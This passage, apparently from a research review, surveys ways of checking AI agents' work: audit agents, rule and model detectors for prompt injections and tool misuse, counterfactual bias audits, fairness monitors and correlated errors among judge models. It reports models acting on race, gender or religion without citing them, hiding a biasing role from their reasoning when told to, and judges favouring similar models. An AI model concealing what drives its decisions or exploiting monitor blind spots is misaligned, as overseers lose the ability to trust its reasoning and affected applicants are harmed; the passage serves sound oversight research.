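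The audit measured whether a report matched the record of the work, so an agent could process its data wrongly, report the outcome faithfully and still pass. Queen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of error detection in research records, not of scientific correctness.

### Searching for errors without a list

Queen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closer to an open request. They inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper about protein mutations, leaving out any that were very easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour to review the paper as they would for a conference. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the agent's checkpoints and an audit agent they could question.

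Participants with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without it. The difference is large for such a small group, but 3.5 is only about a tenth of the errors. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the additional records, because the group without the agent had no checkpoints and wasn't allowed to use any AI tools.

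Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real mistakes already in the paper, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. In one session, the audit agent claimed there was a statistical inconsistency. The reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted this, and the agent withdrew the claim.

Published papers with known errors offer a more natural test. Luo and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that language models struggled to reliably identify errors in academic manuscripts. That result predates models such as GPT-5.6-Sol.

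### Rules and models on the same messages

Gosmar and Dahl directly compared two model readers with rules. They had Grok 4.7 write 1,000 messages like those agents exchange while planning a trip. Half were harmless, and the rest contained prompt injections, attempts to extract data, misuse of tools, false identities or hallucinations. The rules were four text patterns that matched typical attack phrases, such as requests to enable a "developer mode". The readers were small open models running on a laptop.

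| | Four rules | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages caught, of 500 | 130 | 419 | 217 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 500 | 50 | 57 | 11 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Typical time per message | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 9.4 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The rules caught none of the 100 hallucination messages, while Gemma caught 68. The zero was predictable because nobody had written a rule for hallucinations, but it illustrates the case for a second model that reads the work. Gemma could recognise some false statements from its general knowledge, without a list of them.

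The 68 needs careful interpretation because only 40 of the 100 messages stated something false. Another 30 made unsupported statements, and the other 30 were requests designed to make another agent invent something. Gemma also could not look anything up, so it could only detect errors about facts it had learned in training. It would have had no basis for judging the institute's 94.1%.

Gosmar and Dahl list other limits. Messages written by one language model may be unusually easy for another to classify. Most of the difficult attacks lacked the phrases that the rules matched, and many of the harmless messages were written to include them, so the rules may perform better on real traffic than they did in the test. Almost every conversation was a single message.

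Adding the rules to Gemma made the results worse. The rules found no bad message that Gemma had missed, and they raised 27 new false alarms. A better combination let the two most precise rules flag messages on their own and sent everything else to Gemma. This gave the same result as Gemma alone, but Gemma read 89 fewer of the 1,000 messages.

Much of the difference between the two models came from the thresholds. Qwen tended to give lower risk scores, so many bad messages fell below the threshold. When Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, Qwen's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while the share of harmless messages it flagged rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. An operator who keeps a judge's default threshold may therefore miss many of the bad messages the judge could detect.

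### Judgements that no record settles

The judges did best when they could compare a claim with a record. But many defects in research are matters of judgement, such as a question that isn't worth asking or an approach that is unlikely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

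Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten recruited researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first the researchers barely agreed. Preferences based on one researcher's initial scores matched those of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. For preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, agreement rose to 68%.

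For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They estimate that another expert would agree with that researcher on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than chance.

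Some of the errors came from irrelevant features of the prompt. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a similar test of judgement in research and engineering, handles this by asking every question in both orders and counting an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. The models in *TASTE* also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given these examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

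The test may be unfair to both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a smaller gap between model and human judges when they ranked several proposals on the same research question. On a scale where 1 means a judge's ranking matches that of a panel of human experts and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, GPT-4.1 scored 0.42 and individual human reviewers averaged 0.57.

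Training can give a judge model some of the standard it lacks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose judges performed at about chance when predicting which of two options scientists would rate as more novel, feasible or probable. After training on scientists' judgements, a biology model reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Human experts agreed with each other 61% of the time. The trained judge learned to predict what scientists prefer, which can differ from what turns out to be correct.

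A judge reviewing the hospital's rejection of the laboratory technician would face both difficulties. It could check the facts in the note against the CV and the job description, but whether a gap in employment should count against an applicant is a question of standards. To find out whether the name mattered, the judge would need a second run to compare, as Xin Xu's sycophancy monitors did.

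## The case for comparing many matched cases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden biases in language models. One loan applicant they invented was a 55-year-old janitor with a credit score of 567 and a stated income of $156,564, who wanted to borrow $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. In one version he was Caucasian, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application because the income seemed implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. In another he was African American, and the model approved the loan, citing the same income as strong.

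A reviewer who read either decision alone would find little wrong with it, because the income is odd for a janitor but also high enough to support a loan. Only the comparison shows that the model treated the same fact in two ways. Even this pair could be a coincidence, because the model's answers vary from run to run. The evidence comes from repeating the comparison over 1,490 such pairs, in which the model approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often.

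Bias is a shift in decisions between cases, so a single run can't show it, as the theory of hyperproperties also implies. Comparing cases requires only an attribute to vary, not a record of the right decision, which nobody has for most applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a program can propose these attributes, so nobody has to list the kinds of bias first.

### From a pile of applications to a list of biases

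Their pipeline starts with a collection of inputs, such as 1,336 CVs. A program sorts them by content into ten clusters and takes three from each, so that the sample of 30 covers different kinds of applicant. OpenAI's o3 model reads the sample and proposes attributes that might sway a decision, along with instructions for adding and removing each one. It has no access to the decisions of the model under test.

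A cheaper model then writes two versions of each input for each attribute. "Neil" might become "Neila", or a CV might gain the words "fluent in Spanish". A third model reads up to 100 pairs per attribute and rates whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. The pipeline keeps an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs pass. Across three tasks, this check removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes.

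The pipeline looks only for influences that the tested model's reasoning doesn't cite as reasons. It therefore collects the model's reasoning on unaltered inputs and drops any attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of responses. It tests the remaining attributes on about 200 pairs, then repeatedly doubles the sample. At every stage, it also applies the 30% limit to the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed.

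### McNemar's test and the religion example

Most pairs reveal nothing, because the model accepts or rejects both versions. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision flips. Let b be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and c the number where it accepts only the other version. If the attribute has no effect, flips should be equally common in both directions. The test statistic is

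χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a large value means that the imbalance is unlikely to be chance. The size of the bias is (b − c) / n, where n is the number of pairs.

In one test on Claude Sonnet 4, the two versions of each loan application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, so its decision flipped in their favour about 92 more times than against them. The p-value was about one in a million. These figures imply roughly 355 flips in total, about 224 in their favour and 131 against them.

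The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, but the model treated it as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A search through many attributes will also turn up false biases. If an auditor tests 100 harmless attributes and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about five will look like biases by chance. To correct for this, the pipeline divides 0.05 by the number of attributes it tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 attributes, it would accept only p-values below 0.0005.

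Checking the results after each stage gives chance further opportunities, so the pipeline sets a much stricter threshold for stopping early:

αₛ = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t)),

where t is the share of the data used so far, z is the cut-off that corresponds to the final threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the final threshold is 0.001, the threshold halfway through is about 3 in a million. The pipeline also abandons an attribute once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early reduced the total cost by about a third.

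### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models decide whom to interview for a technology job, whether to approve loans, and whom to admit to a university. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). All date from 2025 and are now well behind the newest models. The table lists the attributes that raised acceptance but that the models usually didn't cite.

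| Task | Attribute that raised acceptance | Models affected, of 7 | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 CVs) | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Black, or a name that suggests it | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | Spanish ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500 applications) | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| | Error-free English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
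| | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions (1,500 applications) | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

An earlier manual study had already found the gender and race effects on the same CVs. The effects of Spanish ability, English proficiency and writing formality were new, and an audit limited to the usual demographic categories would have missed them. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description didn't mention any language. In Gemma 3 27B's output, a holiday loan was a "significant red flag" when the applicant wrote casually, but the applicant's finances outweighed this concern when the same request was in formal English.

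Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four models to find out whether the Spanish effect was simply a preference for people who speak several languages. In the first 200 pairs, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German were mostly close to zero. This suggests the models may have been responding to ethnicity or culture, but none of these effects remained statistically significant after the full correction for multiple tests.

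The new biases also depended on the task. Formal writing made no significant difference in hiring. Good English had a large effect there, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of responses, so the pipeline didn't count it as a hidden bias.

Arcuschin and colleagues say that only 35 of the 52 biases they detected have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This check makes their statistics look weaker than they are, because the formula for the intervals treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, which makes the intervals too wide for paired data.

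An attribute that the pipeline doesn't report may still affect the model's decisions. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. They also planted strong secret biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions, and the pipeline caught 34 of 40. Its recall is probably lower for small natural biases, because the planted instructions told the model to always approve one group and reject the other.

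### Why stated reasoning is a poor sign of bias

Many operators monitor an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reveals many influences. On the loan task, 99 attributes significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, and the model cited 96 of them often enough for the pipeline to exclude them. But the cutoff for exclusion was 30% of responses, so a monitor that read one response could still miss one of these attributes more often than not.

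The attributes that models leave out of their reasoning include gender, race and religion, which are among those an auditor most wants to know about. The models instead give an ordinary financial or academic argument that a monitor has no reason to question. QwQ-32B had extra training in reasoning, but it cited almost the same share of its influences as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a sibling model without that training (97.0% compared with 97.2%).

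A mention of race isn't reliable evidence of bias either. In the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted an applicant's likely ethnicity as a benefit to diversity. In the loan task, it noted demographic details and then called them irrelevant. A monitor that searched for mentions of race would flag Grok often and GPT-4.1 rarely, even though GPT-4.1's admissions decisions shifted by 2.6 points when the applicant's apparent race changed.

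Instructions can also remove the evidence from the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, respond to political statements as a Republican. This raised its rate of agreement by 19.4 points, and 18% of its responses mentioned the role. When they told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped and the increase in agreement was 23.4 points.

Comparing outputs can also miss bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's stated race or gender changed a model's internal representations but hardly changed the reading level of its answers. A tendency that doesn't affect the output in one test could still affect decisions in another task.

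### How many cases a comparison takes

Small biases require large samples. To compare two separate groups of applicants, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

cases per group, where p is the acceptance rate and d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. For a 3-point gap near 50% acceptance, n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 cases per group.

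Pairing reduces this number, because differences between applicants no longer add noise. The formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²,

where q is the share of pairs that flip. If 20% flip, the auditor needs about 1,740 pairs, or 3,480 decisions instead of 8,800. Correcting for many attributes raises the number again. With a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the same test takes about 3,800 pairs.

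Randomness in the model makes q larger, since some decisions would flip even if the auditor submitted the same CV twice. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested this on newer models by changing the demographic cues in CVs and having the models score them again. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor GPT-6.1 Sol showed a statistically significant change in scores or rankings. Changing the cues altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning it on unchanged CVs, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists less than a rerun did. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the models are unbiased, because their instability could hide a small effect. An auditor therefore has to measure how often decisions change when the input stays the same.

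The format of the question also affects the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes four audits that reached different conclusions about bias in models built for quick decisions. One found that swapping pronouns shifted verdicts by 1 to 18 percent on pairs of occupations. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, partly because the model often chose "don't know". When a third audit removed that option, confident stereotyped answers replaced the abstentions.

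### Monitors that estimate fairness during deployment

An operator can also look for bias in an agent's real decisions as it makes them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that, after every decision, update an estimate such as the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan. Each update took less than a millisecond.

These monitors report an interval and a confidence level because a yes-or-no verdict would hide the uncertainty in their estimates. They can only estimate a group's chance of approval, since they have a finite number of decisions to work from. If a bank has approved six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another, the two groups could easily have the same chance of approval.

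For a probability that doesn't change, Cano and colleagues give the interval R ± ε, where R is the approval rate so far and

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t).

Here t is the number of decisions and δ is the permitted chance of error. After 1,000 decisions with δ = 0.05, ε is about 4.3 percentage points. The uncertainty about a difference between two groups is larger, because it includes the uncertainty about each group.

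This guarantee applies to one moment at a time. A monitor that updates forever will almost certainly produce an interval that misses the true value at some point, so an operator who plans to act on the first alarm needs a guarantee that holds at all moments at once. Cano and colleagues' formula for this stronger guarantee widens the margin to about 9.4 points after 1,000 decisions.

The intervals also depend on assumptions about stability. Cano and colleagues describe a process that flips a coin with a 90% chance of heads for a long time, then switches to a coin with a 10% chance. In the long run, heads and tails are equally common, but a monitor that assumes a single coin would report a bias with high confidence long before the switch. To avoid this, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process's starting state continues to affect its behavior.

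Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, make this assumption for an outside monitor that sees applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not their credit scores. They also assume that the bank's criteria stay the same and that the process has run long enough to settle down. Operators of language-model agents often change the agent's criteria by installing a new model or editing the instructions, and they have no obvious way to know how long the process takes to settle (its mixing time).

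Some monitors can allow for change if they are given its effects. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), a bank's decisions alter the population it serves, since a borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score. The monitor can follow the gap between two groups' average scores because it has a function for calculating how much each repayment or default changes the average. If a default lowers a borrower's score by one point in a group of N people, the group's average falls by 1/N.

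A monitor that compares groups can also find a gap in approval rates that group membership didn't cause, because the applicants in the two groups may differ in income or experience. The monitors that Gupta and colleagues propose avoid part of this problem by comparing only applicants with similar files.

### Finding associations in open-ended text

An agent that writes a summary or a reference letter makes no yes-or-no decision to count. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) turn text into descriptions that can be counted. They had small Llama and Qwen models write short stories about characters of different genders, races and religions, each set in one of 87 places, such as a school. One of the main set-ups used two characters per story and produced over 29,000 stories per model.

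A larger model listed each character's main traits and split compound descriptions into single ideas. A program merged phrases with similar meanings. For every trait Y and group A, it then calculated

S = (n_A − n_min) / N_A,

where n_A is the number of descriptions of group A that include the trait, n_min is the lowest such number among the other groups, and N_A is the total number of descriptions of group A. The framework kept a trait if S was above zero and a chi-squared test, which checks whether the trait's frequency differs between groups, gave a p-value below 0.05. Finally, a model removed traits that belong to a group by definition.

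The framework produced hundreds of associations for most groups. Women in stories about law were more often "nervous", Black characters were more often entrepreneurs, and Asian characters were more often medical professionals. Pan and colleagues chose the groups in advance but not the traits. The pipeline for applications does the reverse, fixing the outcome and leaving the attributes open.

The number of associations is probably too high. Pan and colleagues applied the 0.05 threshold to each trait separately, so some of the hundreds they found are likely due to chance. The score also compares a group only with the group where the trait is rarest, so the same trait can be associated with several groups. "Nostalgic", for example, is a leading association for both white and Asian characters in stories about art and leisure. The number also depends on the wording of the request. When Pan and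 colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for stories about difficulties and conflict, the number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524.

### Attributes that the search misses

The pipeline can't test an attribute that the proposing model doesn't suggest. It also relies on some predefined guidance, since its prompt includes instructions to consider what might influence a "malicious or biased human" and to look especially for protected attributes. That makes its rediscovery of gender and race less impressive, although the prompt didn't mention Spanish or formal writing.

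A broader search can bring in irrelevant attributes, so people still have to decide which ones deserve attention. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to propose possible biases from 150,000 image captions and ended up with 31 categories and 9,594 subgroups. One of its examples concerns the weather in a caption about a woman with an umbrella.

Other attributes are easy to think of but hard to isolate. Arcuschin and colleagues had to drop age because making an applicant look younger also removed years of experience, and CV length because shorter versions lost achievements. They lost 167 of the hiring task's 257 attributes this way. The hospital's screening agent has the same problem, since filling the fourteen-month gap in a CV also gives the applicant fourteen more months of work.

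The pipeline also occasionally produced unrealistic pairs, with unlikely combinations such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, and a model may treat such applications differently from ordinary ones. An obvious test could also make a model more careful than usual. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) tries to prevent this by rejecting any scenario from which an attentive reader could guess the demographic group under test.

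Averages can hide biases that occur only in certain circumstances. Suppose a woman's name helps applicants for nursing jobs and harms applicants for engineering jobs by the same amount. If the audit includes equal numbers of both, b equals c and McNemar's test detects no bias. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job description, so they couldn't tell whether the preference for women extends to other occupations. A bias that appears in one application in a thousand would also be almost impossible to detect unless the auditor already knew which circumstances to reproduce.

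Cost is a bigger obstacle for agents than for models that make a single decision. Arcuschin and colleagues collected about 2.3 million decisions on altered inputs in a study that cost $5,043 in total. If one run of a research agent costs $5, testing one attribute on 1,740 pairs, with two runs per pair, would cost about $17,400. An operator could repeat only the final decision, using the files the agent had already gathered, but this would miss any bias in what the agent looked up.

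### Whether comparison can find factual errors

Matched cases can expose some factual errors if the auditor knows how a change should affect the answer. Suppose the agricultural institute replaces the photographs from unseen farms with much blurrier ones and runs its agent again. The accuracy on those farms should fall. If the report still gives 94.1%, the figure must come from some other experiment. The institute could also swap the yields of the two fungicides in its spreadsheet. If the agent still recommends product X, it isn't basing its conclusion on the data.

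Comparison can also reveal what makes errors more common. Arcuschin and colleagues note that their method could use another measurement, such as a quality score, instead of the yes-or-no decision. An auditor could count the false claims in pairs of reports and check whether the number rises when the user says which result they hope for. The auditor would first need ground truth to identify the false claims.

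The same approach can uncover preferences that lead a judge to overrate weak work. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studied a reward model, which scores answers to guide another model's training. The paper used 50 pairs of responses to identify six likely preferences that nobody had specified, including preferences for padding, prestigious wording and numerical statements of uncertainty. Such features can make an answer look more credible without making it better.

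But comparing matched cases can't reveal a factual error that appears in every version. An agent that blames a virus for a fungal disease may do so whatever name or farm appears in the request. To check for bias, an auditor can rely on the principle that applicants with the same qualifications should get the same decision, even without knowing what that decision should be. The auditor has no similar principle for working out which organism causes the disease.

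## Whether agents and their checkers make the same mistakes

Asking the agent's model the same question again exposes an error only if the model sometimes answers differently. A second model exposes the error only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and a web search helps only if it finds a better page than the one the agent used.

### One model asked in many ways

Hazel Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort a model's wrong answers by asking each question again in other words, with other instructions and with different amounts of randomness. They use three labels:

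- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these versions corrects. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no version gets the right answer, but the model admits doubt in at least one.
- A confabulation is wrong in every version, with no sign of doubt.

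Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes with the random seed. The two meanings overlap when a model is always wrong but in different ways, for example if it attributes a leaf disease to a virus in one answer and a bacterium in the next. Semantic entropy could expose that error, but not a confident one where the model names the same virus every time.

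Hazel Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to answer "I don't know", confident errors will make up more of the remaining errors, and that these show the least uncertainty for detectors to pick up. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered factual questions from memory. When the models were instructed only to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" changed these shares to 4% and 32%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34.2% of the confabulations without the added instruction and 50.4% of the few that remained with it.

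The 50.4% is an average over methods whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The fall in confabulations is also partly due to labelling, because a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt in just one version. The answer a user saw may still have sounded certain. Semantic illusions were the largest group in both cases, at more than 60% of errors, and the detectors missed about 36% of them. Rewording the question has at least some chance of producing the right answer for these.

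### Two checkers that each miss 20%

Suppose the agricultural institute has 50 reports with a misattributed figure, and each of two checkers misses 20% of them, or ten reports. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or two reports. If they miss exactly the same ones, the joint miss rate is 20% and the second checker adds nothing. In between,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

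where m is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 12%, or six reports. The correlation can also be negative, if each checker is good at what the other overlooks, and the joint miss rate is then below 4%.

### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two good models agree because both are right. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate averaged 60%, compared with the one-third expected if models chose randomly among each question's three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

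More accurate models agreed more on their errors. In a regression on the Helm data, the agreement rate was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because when the key is wrong, two models that both pick the correct option count as sharing an error.

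In the same study, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' differences from a human's ratings correlated with one another at roughly 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any quirk in the human's ratings affects all the models' differences. Even so, a hospital that uses a second model to review its screening agent's rejections shouldn't assume the second opinion is independent.

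Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option:

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If observed agreement is 80%, κₚ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

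Among 130 models, κₚ, which measures how similar two models' errors are, rose with accuracy for models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Goel and colleagues designed κₚ for multiple-choice questions and extended it to classification and exact-match answers. They leave free text to future work, so κₚ can't yet be used to compare models' errors in long research reports.

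### Panels of newer models

Three follow-ups from 2026 express shared errors as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had them decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops.

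| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Several prompts and model families (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel was the most accurate, with each judge right 91–93% of the time, but it had the most strongly correlated errors. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on about 4.8%. Using different companies' models didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

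Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when judges make the same mistakes. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number for independent judges is less than one. Some of these items may not have a clear right answer, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree.

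An operator can't use the correlations between pairs of checkers to work out how often the whole panel will fail, as Josef Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For example, suppose there are four errors, and checker A misses errors 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. Each pair shares one missed error, and all three miss error 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares one missed error, but no error is missed by all three. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while a model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

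### The same bad page

Two unrelated models can still make the same mistake if they read the same source. Suppose an agent cites a web page that wrongly blames a virus for a leaf disease, and repeats the claim. A checker that opens the citation will find that the page supports the claim, and one that searches for the agent's sentence may well find the same page or others that copied it.

For an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple chatbots gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a chatbot can be wrong even when a fact-check is already online. If two chatbots rely on the same false page, the second is a poor check on the first, and so is checking only whether an answer has a source.

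A page can also mislead because it is out of date. TRT Haber reports that in Full Fact's later benchmark, several chatbots gave the weekly support rate for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Anyone checking that answer against an older page would have wrongly confirmed it.

According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company Forum AI found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. Citing such an outlet isn't necessarily an error, and Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers.

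Unreliable pages often fail to mislead chatbots with web access. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines. When two chatbots serve as checkers, however, this average matters less than whether both fail on the same stories.

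### Checkers with different training

The most common remedy is to use a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much more often the answers a checker accepts are right, compared with all the agent's answers. For example, if an agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

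Checking by a model from another family gave the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. But shared errors may not be the only reason self-checking adds little. Lu and colleagues found that in 96% of outputs, Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving the problem, so a second check had fewer errors left to catch.

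Hiding the source of an answer doesn't always stop a checker from favoring its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested checkers on answers to questions about medical images without showing where each answer came from. Every checker was still more likely to accept a wrong answer that it had produced itself.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%, but this wasn't significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the test is weak evidence about mistakes that Claude would make and then overlook. Song excluded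 one run of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain.

A weaker checker can be more independent but less useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. They write in their introduction that such mixed panels are the most accurate, but their results show this on only one of two datasets. On the other, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% without the other judges.

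Voting may also waste a panel's independence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Instead of taking a vote, a monitor can send any disagreement to a person, which would catch nearly all the errors in this test but also flag many right answers.

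### Other evidence, calculation and human labels

In Hazel Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that gave a model outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the other methods corrected almost none. The information has to contain the missing fact, but these methods often added material without establishing what the model lacked.

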